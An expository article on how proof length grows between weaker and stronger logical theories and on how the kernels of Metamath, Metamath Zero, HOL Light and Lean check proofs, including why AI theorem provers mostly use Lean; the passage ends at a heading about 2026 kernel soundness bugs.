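A more informative report would list the universes a proof uses, the inductive types it declares, and the places where it defines a set or property by quantifying over all sets or properties. This would give an upper bound on the strength the proof needs, but a different proof of the same theorem might need much less, as Cornaros and Dimitracopoulos showed by proving the prime number theorem in EFA.

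## How much longer proofs get in a weaker theory

EFA can prove the prime number theorem, but that doesn't mean the proof is short. A theorem can be provable in a weak theory even if every proof of it there is too long to fit in any computer. The *speed-up* of a stronger theory over a weaker one is how much shorter the shortest proof of a theorem is in the stronger theory.

We can measure a proof's length in steps or in symbols. Symbols matter more here because a checker has to read every one, and a single step can contain an enormous formula. The choice between the usual systems of logical rules makes little difference to length. Kołodziejczyk, Wong and Yokoyama (2020) note in *Ramsey's theorem for pairs, collection, and proof size* that one can translate proofs between these systems with at most polynomial growth, meaning that a proof of length n becomes no longer than some fixed power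 of n.

### Gödel's speed-up theorem

In 1936 Gödel published a short paper comparing the lengths of proofs in a series of theories. The first, Z₀, is PA. Z₁ adds sets of numbers, Z₂ adds sets of those sets, and so on. Gödel's theorem is that for every computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorem of Zᵢ has a proof of some length n in Zᵢ₊₁ but no proof of length f(n) or less in Zᵢ.

Gödel never gave a proof of his theorem on lengths of proofs. Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, credits Andrzej Mostowski (1952) and Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski (1971) with proofs for length measured in symbols. Gödel had measured length in steps, which is harder to handle. Buss (1994) gave the first publicly known proof for steps in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*.

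The argument of Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski is very short. Let T be a theory that contains Q, and let A be a sentence that T does not prove. Suppose some computable f limits how much proofs grow when we go from T + A back to T. We could then decide whether T + ¬A proves any given sentence B:

1. T + ¬A proves B exactly when T proves "A or B".
2. In T + A, the sentence "A or B" follows at once from the axiom A, so it has a proof only slightly longer than the sentence itself.
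3. If T also proves "A or B", then f gives a limit on the length of its shortest proof in T.
4. A program can go through all texts up to that limit and check whether one of them is such a proof.

But T + ¬A is consistent and contains Q, and no program can decide which sentences such a theory proves, so no such f exists. Since Zᵢ₊₁ proves Con(Zᵢ) and Zᵢ does not, Gödel's theorem follows for proof length measured in symbols. By the same argument, adding any axiom that T does not already prove shortens some proofs by more than any computable function can bound.

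Let Con_T(n) be the sentence "no proof of 0 = 1 in T has at most n symbols". If T is consistent, it can prove this for each n, since there are only finitely many texts to rule out. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the proof needs at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε above 0. Their argument resembles the proof of Gödel's second theorem, but uses a sentence equivalent to "this sentence has no proof in T with at most m symbols". *The Lengths of Proofs* (Pudlák 1998) gives a sharper lower bound of about n/(log n)², up to a constant factor, for one version of first-order logic. In T + Con(T), we can instead substitute n into the axiom Con(T), which takes a number of symbols proportional to the number of digits in n. For n = 2¹⁰⁰⁰, that is a small multiple of 1,000 plus a fixed amount, while T needs roughly 2⁹⁸⁰ symbols, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

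### Boolos's curious inference

In "A Curious Inference" (1987), the philosopher George Boolos gave an example that does not mention proofs or consistency. Ketland (2025), in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, reproduces its five premises, which hold for all n and x. Here s(x) is the next number after x, and the numbers start at 1:

1. f(n, 1) = s(1)
2. f(1, s(x)) = s(s(f(1, x)))
3. f(s(n), s(x)) = f(n, f(s(n), x))
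4. D(1)
5. D(x) → D(s(x))

The conclusion is D(f(5, 5)), with 5 written as s(s(s(s(1)))). The function f is related to Ackermann's function. Premise 3 gives, for example, f(3, 3) = f(2, f(3, 2)) = f(2, 4) = 16.

| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(1, x) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2x |
| f(2, x) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 2^x |
| f(3, x) | 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 | A tower of x twos |
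| f(4, x) | 2 | 4 | 65,536 | A tower of 65,536 twos | Repeated towers |

In the next row, f(5, 3) is already f(4, 4), f(5, 4) is f(4, f(4, 4)), and f(5, 5) is f(4, f(5, 4)).

The direct proof starts from D(1) and reaches D(f(5, 5)) by applying premise 5 a total of f(5, 5) − 1 times. A proof that uses only particular cases of premise 5, such as D(7) → D(8), needs every one of these steps. If it omitted the step from m to m + 1, D could be true of the numbers up to m and false of all larger ones, making everything the proof uses true and its conclusion false. First-order proofs can also use general lemmas, but Boolos showed that in a standard textbook system every derivation still has at least f(4, 4) symbols.

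Second-order logic adds variables for sets and lets any formula define a set. Call a set *inductive* if it contains 1 and contains s(x) whenever it contains x. Let N be the set of objects that belong to every inductive set. N is itself inductive, and every inductive set includes all of N. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Let M be the set of all n such that f(n, x) is in N for every x in N.
2. M contains 1. By premise 1, f(1, 1) = s(1), which is in N. If f(1, x) is in N, so is f(1, s(x)), by premise 2. The set of x with f(1, x) in N is therefore inductive and includes all of N.
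3. If M contains n, it contains s(n). By premise 1, f(s(n), 1) is in N. If f(s(n), x) is in N, then so is f(n, f(s(n), x)), because n is in M, and by premise 3 this is f(s(n), s(x)). So the set of x with f(s(n), x) in N is also inductive.
4. M is therefore inductive and includes all of N. Since 5 is in N, it is in M, and so f(5, 5) is in N.
5. By premises 4 and 5, the objects with property D form an inductive set, so D holds for everything in N, including f(5, 5).

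The whole argument takes a page or two when written out formally, and it never calculates f(5, 5). *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues, 2022) reports that Christoph Benzmüller and Chad Brown checked it in 2007 with the proof assistants Omega and Mizar, at essentially Boolos's own level of detail. Ketland's version in Isabelle/HOL follows Boolos and uses eighteen lemmas, and a reorganised version needs fourteen.

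The example shows what first-order logic loses without induction, so it is weak evidence about the difference in proof length between, say, PA and ZFC. If the objects are the natural numbers and induction applies to D, premises 4 and 5 give D(x) for every x, and the conclusion follows in one more step.

### What it costs to remove lemmas

Many speed-ups occur because the stronger theory has useful lemmas that the weaker one cannot state or prove. Logicians call the use of a lemma a *cut*. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen proved the *cut-elimination theorem*, which states that any proof in first-order logic can be rewritten without cuts. Every formula in the new proof is part of the theorem being proved, apart from changes to the terms in it. Cut elimination therefore removes detours through a larger theory's extra vocabulary, which makes it a good way to show that the theory is conservative over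 a smaller one, but it can also make proofs vastly longer.

Take a property P with P(x) → P(x + 1) for every x, and consider this chain of lemmas:

Lₖ: for every x, P(x) → P(x + 2^k)

L₀ is the assumption about P. Each later lemma follows by using the one before it twice, first to go from x to x + 2^k and then from there to x + 2^(k+1). With n lemmas we can get from P(0) to P(2^n) in a number of steps proportional to n. To remove the lemmas, we replace each use of a lemma with a copy of its proof. Lₙ then needs two copies of the proof of Lₙ₋₁, four of Lₙ₋₂, and finally 2^n uses of L₀. That is 1,073,741,824 uses for n = 30 and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for n = 100.

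More complex lemmas shorten the proof even further. Let J(x) be the formula "for every y, P(y) → P(y + 2^x)", which turns the index k of the chain into a variable. J(0) holds, and J(x) implies J(x + 1) by the same doubling argument. J therefore has the two properties that we need from P, so we can repeat the construction with J in place of P. Each round allows one more exponential. Starting from 0 and applying 2^x six times gives 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and 2^65,536, so six rounds give a short proof of P(2^65,536), although it never proves P(x) for all x.

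Pudlák shows that the proof for n rounds has length polynomial in n if one writes the formulas economically. Without cuts, the number of lines is a tower of exponentials whose height grows with n. The height depends mainly on how deeply connectives and quantifiers are nested in the formulas of the proof with cuts. Buss's *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination* (2012) shows that the height can equal this nesting depth, give or take a constant.

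Even with lemmas, a first-order proof of Boolos's conclusion is too long to write down. If the conclusion had a proof with only f(4, 4) symbols, cut elimination would turn it into a direct proof no longer than a tower of about f(4, 4) twos, which is roughly f(4, 5). But a direct proof needs f(5, 5) steps, which is far more.

### Conservative extensions, fast and slow

A conservative extension may have much shorter proofs of the weaker theory's theorems. Kołodziejczyk and colleagues observe that the best-known cases nearly all follow one of two patterns. When we translate proofs back into the weaker theory, either their length grows at most polynomially, or no fixed number of iterated exponentials bounds the growth. The table calls the second pattern "tower".

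| Stronger theory | Weaker theory | Sentences compared | Growth in the weaker theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBG | ZFC | About sets | Tower |
| ACA0 | PA | About numbers | Tower |
| IΣ1 | PRA | Π2 | Tower |
| RCA0 | IΣ1 | About numbers | At most polynomial |
| WKL0 | RCA0 | About numbers | At most polynomial |
| WKL0 with Ramsey's theorem for pairs | RCA0 | Π2 | At most polynomial |

Pudlák proved the result for NBG, which adds classes to set theory, in 1986. Let t(n) be a tower of n twos. NBG can prove in about n² symbols that ZFC has no contradiction with at most t(n) symbols, while ZFC needs at least t(n)^ε symbols for some constant ε > 0. NBG can define a property that holds for x + 1 whenever it holds for x, and that implies ZFC has no contradiction of length x. Because the definition quantifies over classes, NBG can't use induction to conclude that all numbers have the property. But rounds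 like those above give a short proof that t(n) has it. Ignjatović proved the result for IΣ1 over PRA in 1990.

WKL0 is RCA0 plus a principle about infinite trees. Jeremy Avigad showed in the 1990s how to translate a WKL0 proof into an RCA0 proof line by line. The translation replaces each formula with a statement about what would hold after adding suitable branches to the trees. Lemmas in the original proof remain lemmas in the new one, so cut elimination is unnecessary and the proof grows only polynomially.

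The speed-up also depends on the base theory. Ramsey's theorem for pairs gives no large speed-up over RCA0, but it gives a tower speed-up over RCA0*, a version of RCA0 with only the induction of EFA. In RCA0* an infinite set can be so sparse that one cannot count arbitrarily many of its members. Ramsey's theorem implies that if one can count x members in every infinite set, one can count 2^x, which has the same effect as one of the rounds above. Kołodziejczyk and Sun (2026), in *The cohesive and stable Ramsey theorems and proof size*, split the theorem into its two standard halves. The first half finds an infinite set on which, for each number, the pairs containing it eventually all have the same colour. This half alone gives the tower speed-up. The second half assumes that the colouring already has this property, and it gives at most polynomial speed-up for a wide class of sentences.

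Even two axiom lists for the same theory can give proofs of very different lengths. *Speedup for Presburger Arithmetic* (Daoud and Pakhomov, 2025) compares two natural axiomatisations of Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. One uses axioms of unlimited quantifier depth, as the induction scheme does, and the other does not. Some theorems have proofs that are about two exponentials shorter in the first.

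### Whether ordinary theorems are affected

These gaps may matter little in ordinary mathematics. Most of the sentences that show the largest gaps are about consistency or were constructed to produce a gap. Pudlák concedes that for natural statements, logicians can prove lower bounds on proof length only in very weak proof systems. Nobody has shown that a well-known theorem of number theory has a short proof in ZFC but only infeasibly long ones in PA. This could mean that such theorems are rare, or that the available methods cannot detect them.

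Results for the theories that mathematicians use in practice are somewhat reassuring. According to the abstract quoted in Zach's *Caldon and Ignjatović on Mathematical Instrumentalism*, Caldon and Ignjatović found that several theories from reverse mathematics with powerful principles have only polynomial speed-up over IΣ1. Le Houérou and Patey (2026), in *Largeness notions and polytime translation for ∀Σ⁰₃-consequences of RT²₂*, extend the polynomial result for Ramsey's theorem to more complex sentences, using a base theory slightly stronger than RCA0. Still, getting an actual proof in PRA requires the step from IΣ1 to PRA, where the tower can appear.

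Even a theory as weak as Q has short proofs of many individual facts about very large numbers. The property P in the example above needed no induction, only a few laws of addition and exponentiation. A formula like J, which provably holds at 0 and passes from x to x + 1 but may not provably hold for all x, is called a *definable cut* (a different use of the word "cut"). Pudlák uses such formulas to show that if EFA proves a bounded formula for every x, then Q proves it for each particular n, with a proof whose length is polynomial in the number of digits of n.

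Removing lemmas from a real proof does not always make it much longer. In *On proof mining by cut-elimination*, Leitsch applies a form of cut elimination, which removes lemmas, to Hillel Fürstenberg's topological proof that there are infinitely many primes. The result is essentially Euclid's argument, which is short.

Libraries of checked proofs provide some practical evidence, though it does not measure the speed-up from stronger axioms. Thiago Felicissimo, Frédéric Blanqui and Ashish Barnawal built a tool that translates proofs from the proof assistant Matita into Agda. Unlike Agda, Matita allows *impredicative* definitions, which quantify over a collection that includes the thing they define, as Boolos's definition of N does. The tool translated proofs of Fermat's little theorem and Bertrand's postulate, but it works by finding suitable universe levels for the existing proof, so it succeeds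 only where the proof never needed impredicativity. Measuring how much longer proofs get in a weaker theory would require taking proofs that do use the extra strength and finding replacements for them.

### What this means for an automated prover

A prover has limited time and memory, and long proofs are hard to find as well as to store. If there are ten plausible choices at each step, a blind search has 10²⁰ possibilities for a 20-step proof and 10⁴⁰ for a 40-step proof. Real provers search far more cleverly, but length still makes proofs harder to find. Even polynomial growth in length can be too much. Squaring the 13 million lines of the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would give 169 trillion lines.

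Experiments with Boolos's problem show that short proofs can be hard to find. In *Automation of Boolos' Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2026) gave the problem to Sledgehammer, a tool that passes questions from Isabelle to several automated provers, but it ran out of time. They then defined the notion of an inductive set and the property that f(x, y) belongs to the smallest such set. With these two definitions, several provers found a proof on a 2019 laptop, and a single combined definition also worked. The definitions did not strengthen the logic, but they gave the provers the right concepts, and the provers found the necessary lemmas themselves. No such hint would have helped in first-order logic, because every proof there is too long to write down.

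The prover can search in a stronger theory than the user trusts. If proof length grows polynomially in the weaker theory, as with WKL0 over RCA0, a program can translate the proof and a checker for the weaker theory can confirm it, provided the result is still of manageable size. If the length grows as a tower of exponentials, the translation may be impossible to carry out. The user can rely on the conservation theorem instead, but must then trust both that theorem and a checker for the stronger theory.

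A prover that works only in the weak theory may fail on a theorem that is provable there because every proof is too long. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that the theorem needs stronger axioms. During training, the prover also earns no reward for a theorem whose shortest proof exceeds its length limit, even if a slightly stronger theory has a proof that fits.

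## How checkers for different logics work

The length of a certificate depends on the checker as well as the theory, because one kernel may do in a single step what takes another thousands. Metamath, Metamath Zero, HOL Light and Lean divide the work between kernel and certificate in very different ways. One small theorem is enough to compare them: if a is true, then b → a is true, whatever b is. Since 17 is prime, for example, it is also true that if it is raining, 17 is prime. The usual proof has three lines:

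1. a (assumption)
2. a → (b → a) (an axiom of propositional logic)
3. b → a (modus ponens, lines 1 and 2)

### Metamath

Norman Megill developed Metamath in 1990 around a single operation, substitution. A Metamath file declares symbols and axioms, then lists theorems with their proofs. The letters in an axiom or theorem are *metavariables*, which stand for any expression of the right kind. The certificate for a theorem is a list of names of variables, assumptions, axioms and earlier theorems. With slightly simplified names, ours is:

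`a b a im h a b a1 mp`

The checker reads this from left to right and keeps a stack, a list that it adds to and removes from only at one end.

| Names read | What the checker does | New entry on the stack |
|---|---|---|
| `a` | Looks up the variable | a is a formula |
| `b a im` | Joins two formulas with an arrow | (b → a) is a formula |
| `h` | Looks up the assumption | a is provable |
| `a b a1` | Puts a and b into the axiom | (a → (b → a)) is provable |
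| `mp` | Applies modus ponens to all four entries | (b → a) is provable |

The file states modus ponens with metavariables p and q: from p and (p → q), infer q. In the last step, the stack holds four entries. The checker uses the first two to substitute a for p and (b → a) for q in the premises, then compares the results, symbol by symbol, with the other two entries. They match, so it replaces all four entries with the conclusion, leaving only the theorem on the stack.

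The checker also has to enforce side conditions like the one on the separation scheme. In Metamath, these all take the same form. The file marks certain variables as distinct, such as x and φ in the axiom φ → ∀x φ, and the checker rejects any substitution that replaces them with expressions that share a variable. Carneiro (2019) writes in *Metamath Zero* that this is essentially the whole algorithm.

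Everything else is in the file, including the meaning of the arrow and the quantifiers. The main library, set.mm, starts from the axioms of ZFC and contains over 40,000 proofs, according to the Metamath home page. Other Metamath databases start from intuitionistic logic, higher-order logic or Quine's set theory New Foundations, and the same checker works for all of them. Replacing ZFC with PA would change the axioms in the file but not the checker, so a strong theory does not require a large kernel.

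This simplicity leaves two gaps. The first is that Metamath treats formulas as strings, so an ambiguous grammar can make a file inconsistent even if its axioms look correct. If a file allowed arrows without parentheses, then ⊥ → ⊥ → ⊥ (where ⊥ is a false statement) could mean ⊥ → (⊥ → ⊥), which is provable, or (⊥ → ⊥) → ⊥. Someone could prove the string under the first reading and use it under the second. Since ⊥ → ⊥ is also provable, modus ponens would then give ⊥. The grammar of set.mm is unambiguous, but the checker does not confirm this.

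The other gap is in definitions, which are ordinary axioms in Metamath. The checker would accept "c = c + 1" as the definition of a number c. A separate test can confirm that a definition only introduces an abbreviation, but only one of the 17 Metamath checkers that Carneiro counted in 2019 included it.

A Metamath certificate has to contain every step. Metamath Proof Explorer's *Theorem 2p2e4* (1999) is a proof that 2 + 2 = 4, which takes the following route:

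2 + 2 = 2 + (1 + 1) = (2 + 1) + 1 = 3 + 1 = 4

These few equations rest on many earlier theorems about equality, sets and complex numbers. In *Trying to understand 2p2e4*, the Metamath user Anarcocap-socdem (2024) reported that the proof of 2 + 2 = 4 uses 619 of these theorems, with 12,178 steps in all. Without lemmas it would have about 5.9 trillion steps. These counts treat the basic laws of complex numbers as axioms. The checker mmverify.py has about 690 lines of Python, so one could print the checker and the whole proof in one long document.

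### Metamath Zero

Carneiro designed Metamath Zero to close these gaps while keeping the checker small and fast. It stores formulas as trees, so the two readings of ⊥ → ⊥ → ⊥ are different objects. It also has a built-in rule for unfolding definitions and checks that each definition is only an abbreviation.

Metamath Zero keeps the statement and the proof in separate files. A readable text file contains the axioms, the theorems and the definitions needed to state them. A binary file contains the certificate, which may introduce its own lemmas and definitions but no new axioms. Carneiro imagines a competition to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, in which the organisers publish the text file and accept certificates from anyone, including huge ones written by machine learning systems. The organisers' file has to define whole numbers and powers, but not the modular forms that appear in the proof.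 Metamath cannot separate the files this way, because a ban on new axioms would also rule out new definitions.

The certificate for our theorem is a stream of 16 instructions. They make the verifier do the following:

1. Record a as an assumption.
2. Build the formula b → a and save it as number 3.
3. Build a → (b → a), using number 3 for the second half, and confirm that it is an instance of the axiom.
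4. Recall the assumption and formula 3, and apply modus ponens.

The saved formula is important for speed. The verifier builds formulas only when instructed to, so the program that writes the certificate can ensure that the verifier never builds the same formula twice. Two formulas are then equal only if they have the same memory address. The verifier compares these addresses, which takes the same time however long the formulas are.

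The file also stores a pattern of five instructions for later uses of our theorem. The first three require the conclusion to be an arrow with b on the left and a on the right. The other two require a proof of a to be on the stack. Because the certificate specifies each step, the verifier never searches, and its running time for realistic proofs is proportional to their length.

The verifier also runs as a separate process. If a kernel is part of a large C++ program, an error anywhere in that program can overwrite the kernel's memory. The operating system normally prevents one process from overwriting another's memory, so bugs in the rest of the proof assistant can't corrupt the verifier this way.

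In 2019, Carneiro's Metamath Zero verifier checked a translation of Metamath's set.mm library, which then had over 34,000 proofs, in 195 milliseconds. The fastest Metamath checker took 927 milliseconds on the same kind of processor. Carneiro concedes that the comparison favours Metamath Zero, because the translation adds information and rearranges the proofs to make them easier to check. The translation also left Metamath's definitions as axioms, so the test did not include checking definitions.

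Newer measurements use smaller files. *Carnap Ten Years Later* (Leach-Krouse, 2026) describes mm0-zig, a second verifier that closely follows Carneiro's. It checked a Peano arithmetic file with 2,723 axioms and theorems in 7.1 milliseconds, compared with 6.1 for Carneiro's. Nobody appears to have published a newer time for set.mm.

Leach-Krouse wrote mm0-zig for Carnap, a website that has marked over four million logic exercises. Carnap supports more than fifty textbook systems of logic, and adding each one used to require changing the program. In the new design, each system is a file listing its symbols and axioms, and the verifier stays the same.

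### HOL Light

HOL Light usually doesn't produce a certificate for a proof. It follows the design of LCF, a prover that Robin Milner developed in the 1970s, and makes theorems a protected data type. Its kernel, a module in the programming language OCaml, defines this type as `thm`. Any part of the program can read a theorem, but OCaml's type system lets only the kernel's functions create one. A search procedure can therefore run in the same program as the kernel without anyone having to trust it.

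A theorem in HOL Light has the form Γ ⊢ p, where Γ is the set of assumptions that p depends on. John Harrison's overview, *HOL Light*, lists ten primitive rules and describes equality as essentially the only built-in logical constant. HOL Light defines the other connectives from it. For example, b → a is short for (b ∧ a) = b, since adding a to b makes no difference exactly when b implies a. Starting from the theorem ⊢ a, we can reach ⊢ b → a like this:

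1. {b} ⊢ b, by the rule that any statement follows from itself.
2. {b} ⊢ b ∧ a, from line 1 and ⊢ a.
3. {b ∧ a} ⊢ b, by the same rule as line 1 and the definition of ∧.
4. ⊢ (b ∧ a) = b, by the rule that two statements are equal if each follows from the other.
5. ⊢ b → a, by the definition of the arrow.

Lines 2 and 3 take several primitive steps each, because ∧ is also defined from equality. A function called `DISCH` makes all the calls to the kernel, so the user writes the whole proof as one short command. HOL Light has thousands of lines of such functions, all outside the kernel.

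HOL Light keeps each theorem but discards the steps that proved it, which saves a lot of memory but leaves no proof for another checker to verify. Anyone who doubts a theorem has to rerun the program that produced it, and trust OCaml as well as the kernel. The OpenTheory project avoids this problem by recording the calls to the kernel as they happen. According to *The OpenTheory Standard Theory Library*, the provers HOL4 and ProofPower implement the same logic as HOL Light, so they can replay these records in their own kernels.

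The kernel is close to minimal. Hurd (2011), in *necessity of the primitive inference rules*, believes that transitivity, which infers t = v from t = u and u = v, is the only removable rule. Without it, one can still use u = v to show that the statements "t = u" and "t = v" are equal, and then infer the second from the first. This takes three kernel calls instead of one.

The HOL Light kernel had 396 lines of code in September 2016, or 672 with comments and blank lines, according to a page of programming notes also called *HOL Light*. Debian's older copy of the kernel file, *fusion.ml* (2012), has 671 lines in total.

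### Lean

In Lean, a proof of b → a is a function that turns any proof of b into a proof of a. If h is a proof of a, the function can ignore its input and return h:

`fun (hb : b) => h`

To check this, the kernel works out the function's type. It assumes that `hb` is a proof of b, finds that `h` has type a, and concludes that the whole function has type b → a. This is the type in the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof.

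The stored term has no names. Each variable is a number that counts outwards through the functions around it, starting from 0. The complete certificate, which also introduces a, b and h, then has this form:

`fun Prop, fun Prop, fun 1, fun 1, 1`

The three 1s stand for a, b and h, in that order, because each one has a different number of functions around it.

Beyond what the other checkers do, Lean's kernel has to recognise when two types are equal even though they are written differently. For example, Lean accepts `rfl`, the proof that anything equals itself, as a proof of 2 + 2 = 4, because the kernel evaluates 2 + 2 and gets 4 on both sides. The kernel needs many different abilities to do this for all of Lean's language.

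| Feature | What the kernel has to do |
|---|---|
| Computation | Unfold definitions, apply functions and run recursive definitions |
| Proof irrelevance | Treat any two proofs of the same proposition as equal |
| Universe levels | Compare expressions such as max(u, v + 1) for all values of u and v |
| Inductive types | Check that a declaration is safe and work out its induction rule |
| Nested inductive types | Do the same for types such as a tree that contains a list of trees |
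| Large numbers | Calculate with numbers of any length directly |

The safety check on inductive types prevents contradictions. Suppose a user could declare a type T whose objects have the form mk(g), where g is a function from T to proofs of a falsehood. We could then define f by f(mk(g)) = g(mk(g)). Like g, f maps T to proofs of the falsehood, so mk(f) has type T, and f(mk(f)) is a proof of the falsehood. Lean's kernel rejects the declaration of T because its constructor, mk, takes a function whose input has type T.

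Lean defines each natural number after zero as the successor of the one before, so a million is a term with a million successors. The kernel therefore has separate code for large numbers, which stores them compactly and uses ordinary computer arithmetic. The results must agree with Lean's recursive definitions of the arithmetic operations.

The kernel also needs a strategy for choosing which definitions to unfold first when two terms contain many of them. A bad choice can waste a lot of time. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public benchmark that Joachim Breitner announced in January 2026, has small tests for this. On one of them, Lean's official kernel takes 14 seconds, while the nano-lean checker takes about a thousandth of a second. Both check the same proof, so the difference must come from how they do the computation.

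No program can decide in every case whether two Lean terms are equal by computation, so every Lean kernel uses an approximation, and these approximations differ. The Arena allows either answer on 30 of its tests, and the checkers often disagree on them. In one group of these tests, the official kernel accepts that A equals B and that B equals C, but not that A equals C. Rejecting a valid proof does not make a checker unsound, but it means that a certificate can pass one correct Lean checker and fail another. Metamath's rules do not allow such disagreements.

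### Size, strength and speed

| | Metamath | Metamath Zero | HOL Light | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | About 690 in Python (2024) | 730 in C (by 2019), about 4,500 in Zig (2026) | 396 in OCaml (2016) | Over 5,000 in Rust (2025) |
| Rules | Two: use an assumption, apply a theorem (2019) | Three: the same, and unfold definitions (2019) | Ten (2011) | Typing and computation rules, and more for each inductive type (2026) |
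| Axioms | Any the file declares | Any the file declares | Three | Three standard ones |
| Strength | ZFC in set.mm | PA or ZFC in existing files | HOL | ZFC with finitely many inaccessible cardinals |
| Speed | set.mm in 927 ms, or about 8 s with the reference program (2019) | set.mm in 195 ms (2019) | No comparable figure | Mathlib in 63 s, or 33.7 min with the official kernel (November 2026) |
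| Checkers | 17 (2019) | Carneiro's, mm0-zig and a few others (2026) | HOL4 and ProofPower have kernels for the same logic (2011) | 36 entries in the Arena, many of them related (November 2026) |

The line counts are for checkers written in different languages and include different things, so only large differences are meaningful. The 730-line figure comes from the slides *x86 verification from scratch*. The Lean figure comes from MadMode, which puts the core of a Rust checker at over 1,000 lines and the total with imported modules at over 5,000. Lean's checker is several times larger than the first three, but its theory is only slightly stronger than the one Metamath checks with 690 lines. Nearly all the extra code is there to make proofs shorter and easier to write.

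The speeds are hard to compare because the libraries are so different. In 2019, set.mm was a file of 34 megabytes. The export of Mathlib is 5.9 gigabytes, or 112.1 million lines, according to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* page. At 63 seconds, nano-lean reads about 94 megabytes a second, which is close to the 100 megabytes a second that the slides give for Metamath Zero. A megabyte holds a different amount of proof in each format, but Lean's complicated kernel clearly does not have to be slow. (The Arena calculates its times from the number of instructions a checker executes, at a fixed rate.)

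Carneiro's 2019 paper reports that other systems, including Isabelle and Lean, took over an hour to compile their standard libraries, some 10,000 to 100,000 times longer than Metamath Zero took to check set.mm. But compiling a library means running the search procedures that find the proofs, which Metamath Zero's users have already done before the verifier starts. Carneiro calls the comparison unfair for this sort of reason.

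Of the 36 Lean entries, 25 accept the whole of Mathlib, and contributors have written others in COBOL, Fortran and TeX. But the count overstates the number of independent checkers, because several are versions of the same program. According to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* page, Lean4Lean derives directly from the official C++ code and probably shares some of its bugs.

### Moving work into or out of the kernel

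The main drawback of a small kernel is that certificates are long, especially for calculations. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers by the school method takes 10,000 single-digit multiplications, plus additions. A Metamath certificate that follows this method has to justify each of these operations, while Lean's kernel multiplies the numbers in one step. The proof of the Erdős–Mollin–Walsh conjecture below 10¹⁴ relies on this one-step multiplication.

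Translating a certificate from one small kernel to another can also make it larger. Carneiro's Metamath Zero project page reports that translating proofs to OpenTheory makes them about 30 times larger, because of limitations in OpenTheory's basic rules.

Kernel computation also lets a proof include running a program. In Lean, someone can write a program that tests whether a number is prime, prove once that the test is correct, and then prove that 8,053 is prime by running it. Users of Metamath and HOL Light can prove the same theorem about the test, but a proof that applies it to 8,053 has to derive each step of the calculation with the system's ordinary rules.

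The kernel doesn't need to make proofs convenient to write, because an untrusted program outside it can do that. Metamath One, the companion language to Metamath Zero, has search procedures, fills in missing steps and shows errors as the user types. It then compiles the result into a certificate that the small verifier checks. Leach-Krouse's compiler does something similar for students' proofs and lets students leave out details it can infer. With this approach, developers have a second program to write and maintain.

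In a thesis that is also called *Metamath Zero*, Carneiro considers building on an existing system instead. He finds HOL Light promising because its kernel is simple, but not Lean, because its kernel makes a checker "nontrivial" to write and a formally verified checker nearly impossible. The first objection to Lean is weaker now that so many programs in the Arena can check all of Mathlib. The second is about proving a checker correct, which is much harder than writing one.

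A large kernel also makes it harder to work in a weak base theory. Lean's theory is fixed, so checking a PA proof in Lean means treating PA's formulas as data, as the Lean project on bounded arithmetic does with its own weak theories. Most of Lean's automation then no longer applies. In Metamath or Metamath Zero, one only has to write a different list of axioms. The checkers with the smallest kernels are therefore the ones that can handle both the weakest and the strongest theories.

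### Why most AI provers use Lean

Some of the first neural provers used the smaller systems. In 2019 a group at Google released HOList, an environment in which a neural network chooses the next command for HOL Light. In 2020 Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI trained a language model called GPT-f on Metamath, and it proved 56% of the held-out theorems from set.mm. Metamath's users added some of GPT-f's shorter proofs to the library.

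Metamath suits a language model in some ways. Every step is a substitution into a known theorem, so the model only has to produce one kind of step, and the checker can verify it almost instantly. But Metamath has no built-in automation for arithmetic or algebra. Polu and Sutskever had to generate extra training proofs for simple calculations that a Lean user would do with a single command.

miniF2F (2021) tested versions of GPT-f in Metamath and Lean on a benchmark of school and competition problems. With eight attempts per problem, the Metamath version solved 1.6% of the test problems and the Lean version 29.2%. A simple Lean search procedure with no neural network solved 18%, so much of the gap came from Lean's automation rather than the model. The comparison is weak evidence about the two logics, since set.mm is based on ZFC and can express all the same problems.

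Isabelle also has strong automation. In 2022 Albert Jiang and colleagues had a language model write an outline of each proof and used Isabelle's automated provers to fill the gaps. Adding the outlines raised the success rate on the miniF2F test problems from 20.9% to 39.3%. The result did not depend on a large kernel, because Isabelle's automation, like HOL Light's, runs outside the kernel and reduces each proof to basic rules.

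Lean pulled ahead mainly because of the library and tools around its kernel. Mathlib covers much of modern mathematics in a consistent style, so it provides both training examples and the definitions needed to state new problems. Users write search procedures in Lean itself, and a prover can use its error messages to revise a failed attempt. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind trained on Lean, helped achieve a silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Each success gives other developers a reason to choose Lean, because they can reuse its benchmarks and the growing stock of machine-written proofs.

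Checking time is no longer much of an argument against Lean. One of the Arena's tests is a 1.5-gigabyte export of proofs about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations. The official kernel checks it in 11.2 minutes and nano-lean in about 16 seconds.

A user could in principle let an AI system work in Lean and then translate its proof into a form that a smaller kernel can check. Carneiro has done the reverse, translating Metamath's set.mm library into Lean by way of Metamath Zero. Carneiro then used the translated library to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in Lean, which mostly required proving that Lean's natural numbers match Metamath's. Translating out of Lean is harder, because the translated proof has to spell out every computation that Lean's kernel does by itself. Nobody appears to have done this yet for one of the large AI proofs of 2026.

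## How checkers have failed, and what defends them

Lean's developers hoped a simple kernel would avoid the contradictions that people kept finding in Rocq, where many complicated kernel features interact. *Lean4Lean* reports that this worked for Lean 3, whose kernel had no reported soundness bugs in its release history. But in about a month in the summer of 2026, Lean 4's developers fixed at least six soundness bugs in its kernel, most of which people had found with the help of AI models.

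### The July bugs and the false Collatz disproof

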